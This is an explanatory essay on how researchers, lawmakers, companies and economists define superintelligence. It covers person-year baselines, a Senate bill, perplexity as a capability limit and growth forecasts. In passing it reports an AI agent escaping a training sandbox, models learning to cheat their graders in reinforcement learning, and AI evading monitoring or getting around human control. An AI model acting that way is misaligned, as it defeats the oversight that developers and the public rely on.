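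Aguirre defines superintelligence as far surpassing human capabilities in all domains, "outperforming collective human expertise". It is unclear how far this goes beyond full AGI, which he has already described as the type of intelligence that a large collection of top experts would have if they could merge into one. A superintelligence therefore has to outperform a combination that AGI already equals. He also allows its advantage to be in generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures". If speed is enough, a million fast copies of an expert-level system could reasonably count as superintelligent. But his "bare baseline" for imagining a superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. Copies that only match competent professionals would fall far short of that baseline at any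 speed, because each one would be too weak.

### The bars in person-years

One way to compare these groups is in person-years, the work one person does in a year. Ten thousand experts working for ten years supply 100,000 person-years. Everyone alive supplies 8 billion in one year, which is 80,000 times as many. The example corporation is Walmart, which has about 2 million employees. The last column of the table uses the earlier workforce of a million copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person during ordinary working hours. That workforce supplies 10 million person-years each year.

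| Source of the bar | Human group | Time the group has | Technology | Person-years | Time for a million copies to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 10,000 experts, the fewest that fit their description | 10 years | 2010 | 100,000 | About 4 days |
| OpenAI, 2023 forecast | A corporation of Walmart's size | 1 year, for comparison | 2023 | 2 million | About 10 weeks |
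| Ngo | 8 billion people | 1 year | No date | 8 billion | 800 years |

The 800-year figure may soon shrink. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the number of copies grew at the same rate, the workforce would be 800 times larger in about three years and could then supply 8 billion person-years in a single year. If person-years were the right measure, an expert-level system would eventually become a superintelligence by Ngo's standard even if its abilities did not improve.

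A definition with more person-years doesn't necessarily set a higher bar, because person-years leave out how long the group has to think. Ngo's group has 80,000 times as many person-years as the DeepMind group but only a tenth of the time. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and each stage depended on earlier ones. Ten thousand mathematicians with ten years might manage something similar, while 8 billion people with one year might not.

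Person-years also don't measure how good the people are. The 880,000 agent-hours behind the Navier–Stokes proof equal 440 years of ordinary working hours. Even if each agent thought ten times as fast as a person, they would amount to only 4,400 person-years, less than a twentieth of the DeepMind figure. Much more work of merely competent quality would probably have achieved less.

The amount of progress a person-year produces also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. A hundred thousand person-years would therefore have produced much more progress in chips in 1975 than in 2010. This is another reason for a definition to specify a date, and perhaps a field.

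Even within one year, the number of workers is a poor guide to what an organisation achieves. Apple has less than a tenth of Walmart's staff but makes several times its profit. Economists usually look at output or growth instead. Cost also matters. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires even "full AGI" to deliver finished work at a cost competitive with expert teams. An AI workforce could match ten thousand experts and still fail this test if its electricity cost more than their salaries.

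Ngo's definition also doesn't specify how well people coordinate. Genewein and colleagues stipulate that their experts are well coordinated, but Ngo requires only that his 8 billion people work together. His bar is extremely high if they organise themselves perfectly, but for some tasks it is surprisingly low if they behave like actual people. If everyone alive tried to solve one mathematical problem together, the effort would be chaotic, and a small institute might well do better.

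### When people have AI too

OpenAI's more recent definition of superintelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, is AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. The definition comes from an April policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents as a starting point for discussing the move towards superintelligence. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI thinks this transition has already begun, because leading systems have gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and may soon take on projects that last months.

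*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"* (Goldman, 2026) described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, leaving out the condition that those humans have help from AI. Without that condition, the standard is close to Chalmers's AI+, which only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent person. When the condition is included, the AI has to outperform humans and AI working together, so the result depends on which AI the humans have.

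If the humans can use the same AI they are being compared with, a sensible person could pass on its answer unchanged and get at least a tie. The AI could then outperform people only when they made its answers worse, which does happen but would be an odd basis for a definition. If the humans have an older or weaker assistant, the AI can win outright, but the definition then needs to specify the assistant, just as the DeepMind bar specifies 2010 technology.

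A single copy of the expert-level system fails with almost any choice of assistant. A leading surgeon or physicist is already better than the system in her own field, and having a chatbot check her reasoning doesn't make her worse. A million copies would produce far more than one assisted genius could. But if she can use the million copies as her assistants, she is ahead again, because she has their work plus her own judgement.

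A general objection to comparing AI with people who use the best tools available is that every advance in AI also improves those tools, so AI may never outperform the people using them. AI could be doing nearly all of the world's research and still not count as superintelligent under a strict reading, because people using AI would be doing just as well.

Genewein and colleagues respond by fixing the date. This works, but it creates two problems. Nobody can assemble ten thousand experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and see what they achieve in ten years, so any verdict will be a guess about what they would have done. A fixed standard also becomes easier to meet over time. Bostrom noted that present-day humanity may be close to a superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. By 2050, an ordinary company with good software might outperform the experts of 2010 at most things,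 yet it would be strange to call that company a superintelligence.

A rising bar may also be easier to reach than the objection implies. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help AI more than they help people. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat the computer playing alone, but by most accounts the player now adds very little. If the same happened in nearly every field, people with AI would do no better than AI alone. That would meet the "human obsolescence" definition, which requires only a tie, but AI would still not "outperform" people with AI in OpenAI's sense.

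Whether the human baseline should rise as people gain better tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. A baseline fixed at an earlier date is better for tracking how much AI has improved since then. For judging whether people could keep control of a system, the relevant baseline is the people who would face it, with the tools they had by then. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would loosen as people became more capable, and if much of their new capability came from AI, it would be hard to tell how much of that capability was their own.

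## How companies, lawmakers and public statements define the term

When a statute, petition or safety pledge uses the term "superintelligence", its definition can determine whether a company may build an expert-level system. The people who write such texts mostly don't use Good's or Bostrom's definition, and they don't agree on another.

### A bill in which matching humans is enough

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or could easily be modified to have all three.

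| What the AI must make possible | Does the expert-level system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Working autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives | Yes, because it can do whole jobs, including projects that last for months |
| Performance that can "match or exceed" that of humans across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour | Yes, unless "human" means the best human |
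| Potentially, changing or enhancing its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" | Probably, but its owner could dispute it |

The phrase "match or exceed" means that a system can qualify without being better than people at anything, and its speed and number of copies are irrelevant. The bill's opening section describes AI advancing toward human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", but the definition requires only "most domains or tasks". Müller and Bostrom had already found in their survey that "most" can be unclear.

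The bill doesn't specify whose performance counts as "human". If it means the average adult's, the expert-level system easily meets the definition, and some current models might too. If it means a skilled professional's, the system barely meets it. The system falls short only if "human" means the best person in each field. That reading is strained, because the bill doesn't include the word "best", as Bostrom's 1998 definition does.

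A company's lawyers would probably focus on the third characteristic. An AI as good as a professional machine-learning engineer could retrain a copy of itself if it had its own parameters and a server. Few owners would give it those, but the definition includes systems that are one easy modification away, and granting a program new permissions is easy. The lawyers might reply that a single copy working at human pace is no more of an "unprecedented" risk than one dishonest engineer, but this argument weakens as the number of copies grows, for the reasons Karnofsky gave. By this definition, the expert-level system is probably a superintelligence, and a million copies of it almost certainly are.

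Because the bill's definition requires all three characteristics, it can also exclude systems that are far more intelligent. A machine that only answers questions, but answers them much better than any living expert, could count as superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. It wouldn't under the bill's, unless its owner could easily turn it into an autonomous agent, which may not be hard in practice.

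Very little in the U.S. Senate bill depends on how superintelligence is defined. Its duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Unless they complied, they could not release the system, which means letting it out of their custody. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. A company that kept a million expert-level copies for its own use would not break the release rule, but it would still have to take part in the testing.

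A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, whereas people could reasonably disagree about whether a model is superintelligent. This makes a count of operations a practical trigger, but it is a poor guide to ability. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer whose models all stayed below that threshold would have no obligations under the programme, even if one of them fully met the bill's definition of superintelligence. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different trigger, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

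The definition matters more for planning. The programme would have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. An official who used Bostrom's definition might start preparing years later than one who followed the bill's wording, under which a system only has to be as good as an ordinary professional.

Three more recent proposals seem to rely on other triggers. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model,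 and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. On that account, a regulator could act against an expert-level system because it was advanced or dangerous, without first ruling on whether it was superintelligent.

### A prohibition with a higher bar

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it.

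The statement's demand does not define superintelligence, but its preamble describes the goal of many AI companies as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that only matches or narrowly outperforms the best expert in each field would not meet this standard. "All humans" might even mean everyone working together, as in Ngo's definition, but an expert-level system falls short on either reading. A company could therefore build and sell such a system without violating the proposed prohibition, although the system would probably count as a superintelligence under S. 2938.

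The word "development" complicates this because developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and a company aiming beyond expert level would reach that level on the way. If the prohibition applies only to a superintelligent system itself, the company could build the expert-level system. If it applies to any project aimed at superintelligence, the same training run could be a breach at one company and allowed at another that planned to stop at expert level. A law would have to specify which of these it prohibits, though a short public statement could leave the question open.

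More strangely, the statement's threshold doesn't match the concerns behind it. The preamble's list of concerns starts with people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, and ends with human extinction. A million cheap copies of a competent professional could cause much of the obsolescence and loss of power without being better than the best human at anything. Aguirre, who heads the institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* against building full AGI, which is a lower threshold than the statement's. Perhaps the higher threshold made the statement easier for a broad group of people to sign.

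### A name for products

Companies use the word for systems that would not meet the statement's description. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own to help them achieve their goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, believed superintelligence should be directed centrally at automating all valuable work.

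The letter doesn't specify what the AI must be better at, or better than whom. "Personal" refers to who controls the system and what they use it for. An expert-level system would serve very well as an on-call lawyer, tutor and doctor, but a much weaker system might too.

Microsoft uses the term more specifically, and its usage is further from Bostrom's. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes very advanced AI that serves people, works within limits and tends to be specific to one domain. One example is "medical superintelligence", which Suleyman expects to reach expert level across all of diagnosis and to help with planning in clinics. King and Nori had already used that phrase for Microsoft's diagnostic system. Bostrom would exclude a system that was smart only at medicine, just as he excluded Deep Fritz for being smart only at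 chess.

If expert-level diagnosis is enough for a medical superintelligence, then the expert-level system would include hundreds of superintelligences in Microsoft's sense, one for each profession, such as medicine, law and accounting. It would still not meet Good's definition of superintelligence.

Suleyman has a serious reason for building systems with one domain and little autonomy: they should be easier to control than general ones, and they could still bring large medical benefits. That supports the design but doesn't justify calling it superintelligence. It is fair to suspect that the term has partly become a brand, which has to attract engineers, investors and customers, and which works better if nobody can show that the product falls short of it. Meta's letter contains no test that a system could fail, and Microsoft's usage lets a system qualify in a single field.

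Zuckerberg and Suleyman could reply that they were naming an ambition rather than a threshold, and that the adjectives make clear which one. That is clear enough for a research programme, but it causes confusion when other people use the same word in a prohibition. Microsoft could finish its medical superintelligence without coming near the system described in the Future of Life Institute's statement, but someone who knew only the names would think the company had announced exactly what the statement opposes.

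The US government has since broadened the term further. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. In that usage, an expert-level system would be a super intelligence, but so would any other system that federal agencies used to call AI, such as a spam filter.

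Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition. If Congress adopted "Super Intelligence" as a legal name for all AI and also passed S. 2938, federal law would contain two nearly identical terms, one for almost any AI and one for AI that at least matches humans and could escape their control.

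Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" with Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company can audit itself whatever its models can do, so a loosely defined term probably does less harm in this accord than it would in a ban.

### A promise without a definition

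OpenAI's promises about superintelligence depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", but didn't define such systems. It also recommended minimal extra regulation for AI about as capable as 2025 systems, and close coordination with several governments if superintelligence arrived too fast for society to adapt in the normal way. Expert-level AI falls somewhere between 2025 systems and superintelligence.

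OpenAI's leaders had taken a similar position in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". The warning is defensible, since rules written for the most dangerous systems would heavily burden ordinary software. But any company that faces stricter rules once its product counts as superintelligent has an interest in a high threshold for those rules, even if it uses the word freely in its advertising.

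Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't rely on a single threshold. They want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that the proposal doesn't give a figure for this limit or say who would enforce it.

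Their case for a limit applies even to perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This reason applies much less to the expert-level system, whose work is no harder to understand than a good professional's. Another professional could check it, although a million copies might produce more work than anyone had time to check.

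The proposal is also a change of emphasis for Altman and Brockman. In 2023, they wrote with Sutskever that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Now they would rather never build it than give up human control. They argue for shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and they point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

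In a commentary on OpenAI's post, Stephen Downes called its proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies must first prove their safeguards work, because a company that couldn't would have to stop. But it is a fair criticism of the proposal as it stands, which gives no number and names nobody to judge the proof.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

For the number, Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, they give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

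loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model scores lower on both measures, so an upper limit on capability would be a *lower* limit on loss.

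In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for perplexity as a measure of intelligence. He argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a lot of data. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and understanding a proof or contract helps in predicting its next line. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

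The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the scores, which OpenAI measures on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, which often got simple sums wrong, had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

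Perplexity is an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people, because its formula doesn't include human performance. Testing humans at predicting tokens wouldn't help, because *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found people worse at it than even fairly small models of the time, none of which could have done a professional job. So the score can't show where expert level is. Someone would have to observe what models could do at each loss and then choose a number. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the published scores by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

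### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan wants to cooperate on measures for pacing AI development, and he considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for outputs that score well, and it learns much of its skill at solving problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, with each model's score on Anthropic's internal capability index.

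| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points.

This drawback is especially serious for anyone trying to identify when AI reaches expert level. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet on GDPval, the share of comparisons with professionals that the model won or tied rose from 12.4% for GPT-4o to 70.9% for GPT-5.2. So on self-contained tasks, most of the progress from well below a typical professional to at least level with one happened while the proposed measure barely changed. Pretraining then improved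 a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the measure may track the next stage of progress better than the last.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change the number without changing what their models can do, by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Even honest companies could get different scores for equally good models. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300, the one that splits it into 300 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 250 has a loss of 1.2. Each company also tests on its own private code, so for now outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are.

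The third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A likely reason is that a model trained for high scores can learn to satisfy its grader, including by cheating, instead of doing what its users want. A limit on loss could therefore produce models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

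Loss can still be useful, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Kaplan would use it alongside other measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. Of these measures, the speedup in AI research is the most likely to detect an expert-level system. Enough copies of a system that does competent AI research could speed up the field considerably, and a limit based on that speedup would apply to their owner whether or not anyone called the copies superintelligent.

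## How economists have assessed AI at and above expert level

Economists usually ask what advanced AI would do to output, wages and jobs, rather than whether it is smarter than people, and they often define it by those effects. For example, Holden Karnofsky defined *transformative AI* in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers put a number on the change, such as Potlogea and Ho (2025), who describe "explosive growth" in *AI and explosive growth redux* as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, world output would double in less than three years, compared with 23 years at the current rate of about 3%.

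Another approach is to ask whether employers could use AI in place of people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs tasks and bundles of tasks better than the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. The expert-level system fits that description if it matches the 90th percentile of practitioners in each field, but not if it only matches the median.

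Definitions based on economic effects are practical because statistical offices already measure output and wages, and nobody has to decide how far above the best lawyer a machine must be. But they mix capability with adoption. A superintelligence used only to prove theorems would hardly change GDP. A cheap system no better than an ordinary clerk could be transformative if firms ran enough copies.

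A workforce that some people would call superintelligent could still be far too small to be transformative. The million fast expert copies described earlier would supply 10 million person-years of work a year, adding 6% to the US labour force of about 167 million people. If labour earns 55% of output, as it roughly does in the US, 6% more labour would produce a one-time rise in output of only about 3%.

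### When machines can replace workers

In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26% if the workforce stays the same, because there are too few workers to make full use of them. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the machines also supply the labour, so doubling them doubles output. The machines' owners can spend part of the extra output on more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer slows growth.

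Growth could be faster still if AI also did the research. Karger and colleagues cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of models in which new ideas raise output and the extra output funds more research, so growth keeps accelerating. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

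In a paper first circulated in 2015, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether an economy is approaching such a "singularity". He argued that the answer depends on how easily people and firms can substitute computing for other things. If computing becomes 10% cheaper and its use rises by 20%, its share of spending grows, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of computing. If its use rises by only 5%, its share shrinks and slower-growing sectors hold back overall growth.

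Nordhaus tested for an approaching singularity using ordinary economic statistics, such as whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital's share of income was rising. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share had risen, as had the share of computers and software within capital, but too slowly to produce a singularity for many decades. His data predate modern language models, so the results may be out of date, but the tests can still be used, and none of them requires a measure of intelligence.

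The best-known model of an economy with AGI is by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) includes it in a review of published forecasts. Korinek and Suh treat all work as a set of tasks that differ in complexity, meaning how much computation they require. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises exponentially. If tasks can be unlimitedly complex, some are always left for people. In the two AGI scenarios, complexity has a limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one scenario and five in the other.

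In the 20-year scenario, growth rises roughly tenfold to about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. Korinek and Suh assume that everyone who wants a job still has one, but labour is no longer scarce, so workers earn no more than the machines that could do the same work. In the five-year scenario, output doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Faster automation therefore seems to make the boom start earlier more than it raises the growth rate.

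Potlogea and Ho introduce GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI that gives even higher figures. With its default settings, annual growth in world output reaches 30% by 2035. According to Cunningham, growth may exceed 20% once AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. He also reports 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated, presumably from more cautious settings. Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

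None of these models requires AI to be better than an expert at anything. In Korinek and Suh's model, output soars because machines do the same tasks as people and are more plentiful. Ability above expert level would matter most for research. But the models do require machines that can do *all* tasks, including plumbing and nursing, while the expert-level system covers only cognitive work.

### Held back by the tasks AI does worst

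The main economic argument against explosive growth starts from the tasks that remain. Suppose that the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing up. Suppose also that AI does a share *a* of all tasks at no cost, and that the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. The same number of people now do only 1 − *a* of the tasks, so output can rise by a factor of

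1 / (1 − *a*)

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output compared with before | Extra growth per year if the change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, with the step from 90% to 99% of tasks adding more than all the earlier steps combined. If AI already does legal research for free, making it the best legal researcher in history adds almost no output while clients still wait months for a hearing. The formula leaves out any benefit from better quality or new products, which is where superintelligence would presumably have its effect. Fixed proportions are also a strict assumption, since people can often replace a scarce service with a plentiful one.

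Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose 2023 forecast is also in Cunningham's review, estimated that cognitive work produces about 60% of the value in the US economy. If the expert-level system took over all of that work and nothing else, output would be 2.5 times as large. Spread over 20 years, this would add nearly 5 percentage points a year to growth, which is enormous by modern standards but far below 30%. However, a system that could do every engineer's job might also design robots to do the remaining work.

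Price changes increase the remaining tasks' share of the economy. When one sector becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on services that have not become cheaper, such as haircuts and care. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It is one reason for the forecast in a 2024 OECD study that AI would add only 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the following decade.

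Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of labour costs on those tasks would cut total labour costs by about 1.2%. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. The calculation is sensible, but the 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do at the time, so we can infer very little from the result about an economy with expert-level AI.

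### Asking economists directly

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about what they expect to happen. They invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 who worked on AI policy at US think tanks and similar organisations. They also surveyed 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

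Of the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology and 24 on the economics of AI. Only two came from a group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Participants were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight.

Each respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

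- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, but it rarely solves difficult problems in new ways.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days, write publishable novels and manage business projects over several days. Robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
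- **Rapid progress:** AI can compete with the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them.

The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted, and respondents were to bear in mind that laws or habits might delay its use. An ability counted only if the AI cost no more than the salary of a suitable professional working for the same time and was about as reliable as people who do the task for a living, so an impressive demonstration that cost $1 million or failed one time in five would not count.

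Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts, meeting at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. They also forecast economic outcomes, both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

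| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
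| Participation in 2050, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expected growth of 3.5% a year if it happened. The US economy grew faster than that, by about 4% a year, between 1951 and 1973. The headline growth and labor force participation figures for 2050 depend somewhat on the weighting. Without it, the economists' median forecasts under the rapid scenario would have been 4.0% and 58%.

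Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compare labour force participation of 55.0% in that scenario with the 59.2% that economists forecast under slow progress. The difference, 4.2% of 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by then, up from 71% in 2023, and labour's share of output to fall from 55% to 45%. They forecast unemployment of only 6%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

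There is a lot of uncertainty around the median forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts and found about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%. Most economists nevertheless preferred modest policies. About 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

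AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. In the slow scenario, people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs in 2030. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs show that AI has already passed that scenario in mathematics, though it has not done so in robotics or everyday work.

### What the rapid scenario contains

The survey paper's main text summarizes the rapid scenario as AI that surpasses humans "in most cognitive and physical tasks". Respondents saw a longer version with specific examples, most of which are less demanding than the summary.

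| What AI can do in the rapid scenario | Level required |
|---|---|
| Carry out day-to-day work while people set the overall direction | Expert |
| Finish years of research in months, weeks or days | Beyond any human in speed, though not necessarily in quality |
| Create game-changing technologies, such as cancer cures tailored to the patient | Top expert at least |
| Write software so well that no human freelancer can outperform it | Equal to the best freelancer |
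| Do the same in customer service, paralegal work and administration | Equal to the best people in those jobs |
| Make an album as good as a Grammy Album of the Year | Top expert |
| Write a Pulitzer-standard novel, adapt it for film, negotiate the contracts and run the marketing, all with one agent | Top expert as a novelist and professional at the rest, with a range that probably no person has |
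| Run the publisher and the film studio like a highly competent chief executive | Expert |
| Drive 99.9% more safely than people do on average | Beyond any human |
| Clean up and fix the plumbing in any home, faster and more reliably than most people | Skilled worker |
| Do every factory task that requires the highest dexterity and judgement | Expert |

Only the research speed and driving safety examples clearly describe AI that exceeds what any person can do. A car that is 99.9% safer has one accident where human drivers have a thousand, and no driver is that careful. The other examples describe AI that is as good as a professional or the best people in a field. Even the software example, "No human can outperform AI", allows a tie between AI and the best engineer.

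The rapid scenario is therefore close to top-expert AI that costs no more than a human, with good robots and a few superhuman abilities. It is more advanced than the expert-level system, which is only as good as a skilled professional and has no body. It would probably meet the definition of superintelligence in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which matching humans is enough, if it could also get around human control. It would not necessarily meet Bostrom's definition, because the description doesn't require AI to *greatly* outperform the best minds in nearly every field.

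Karger and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they would call the AI in the scenario superintelligence, and no survey seems to have asked economists that question. The closest question in the study was whether AI would boost growth more than any earlier technological revolution, including the Industrial Revolution, which is again about effects. Readers cannot tell from the answers whether an economist who forecast 3.5% growth thought the AI was superintelligent, merely expert or something in between.

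### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

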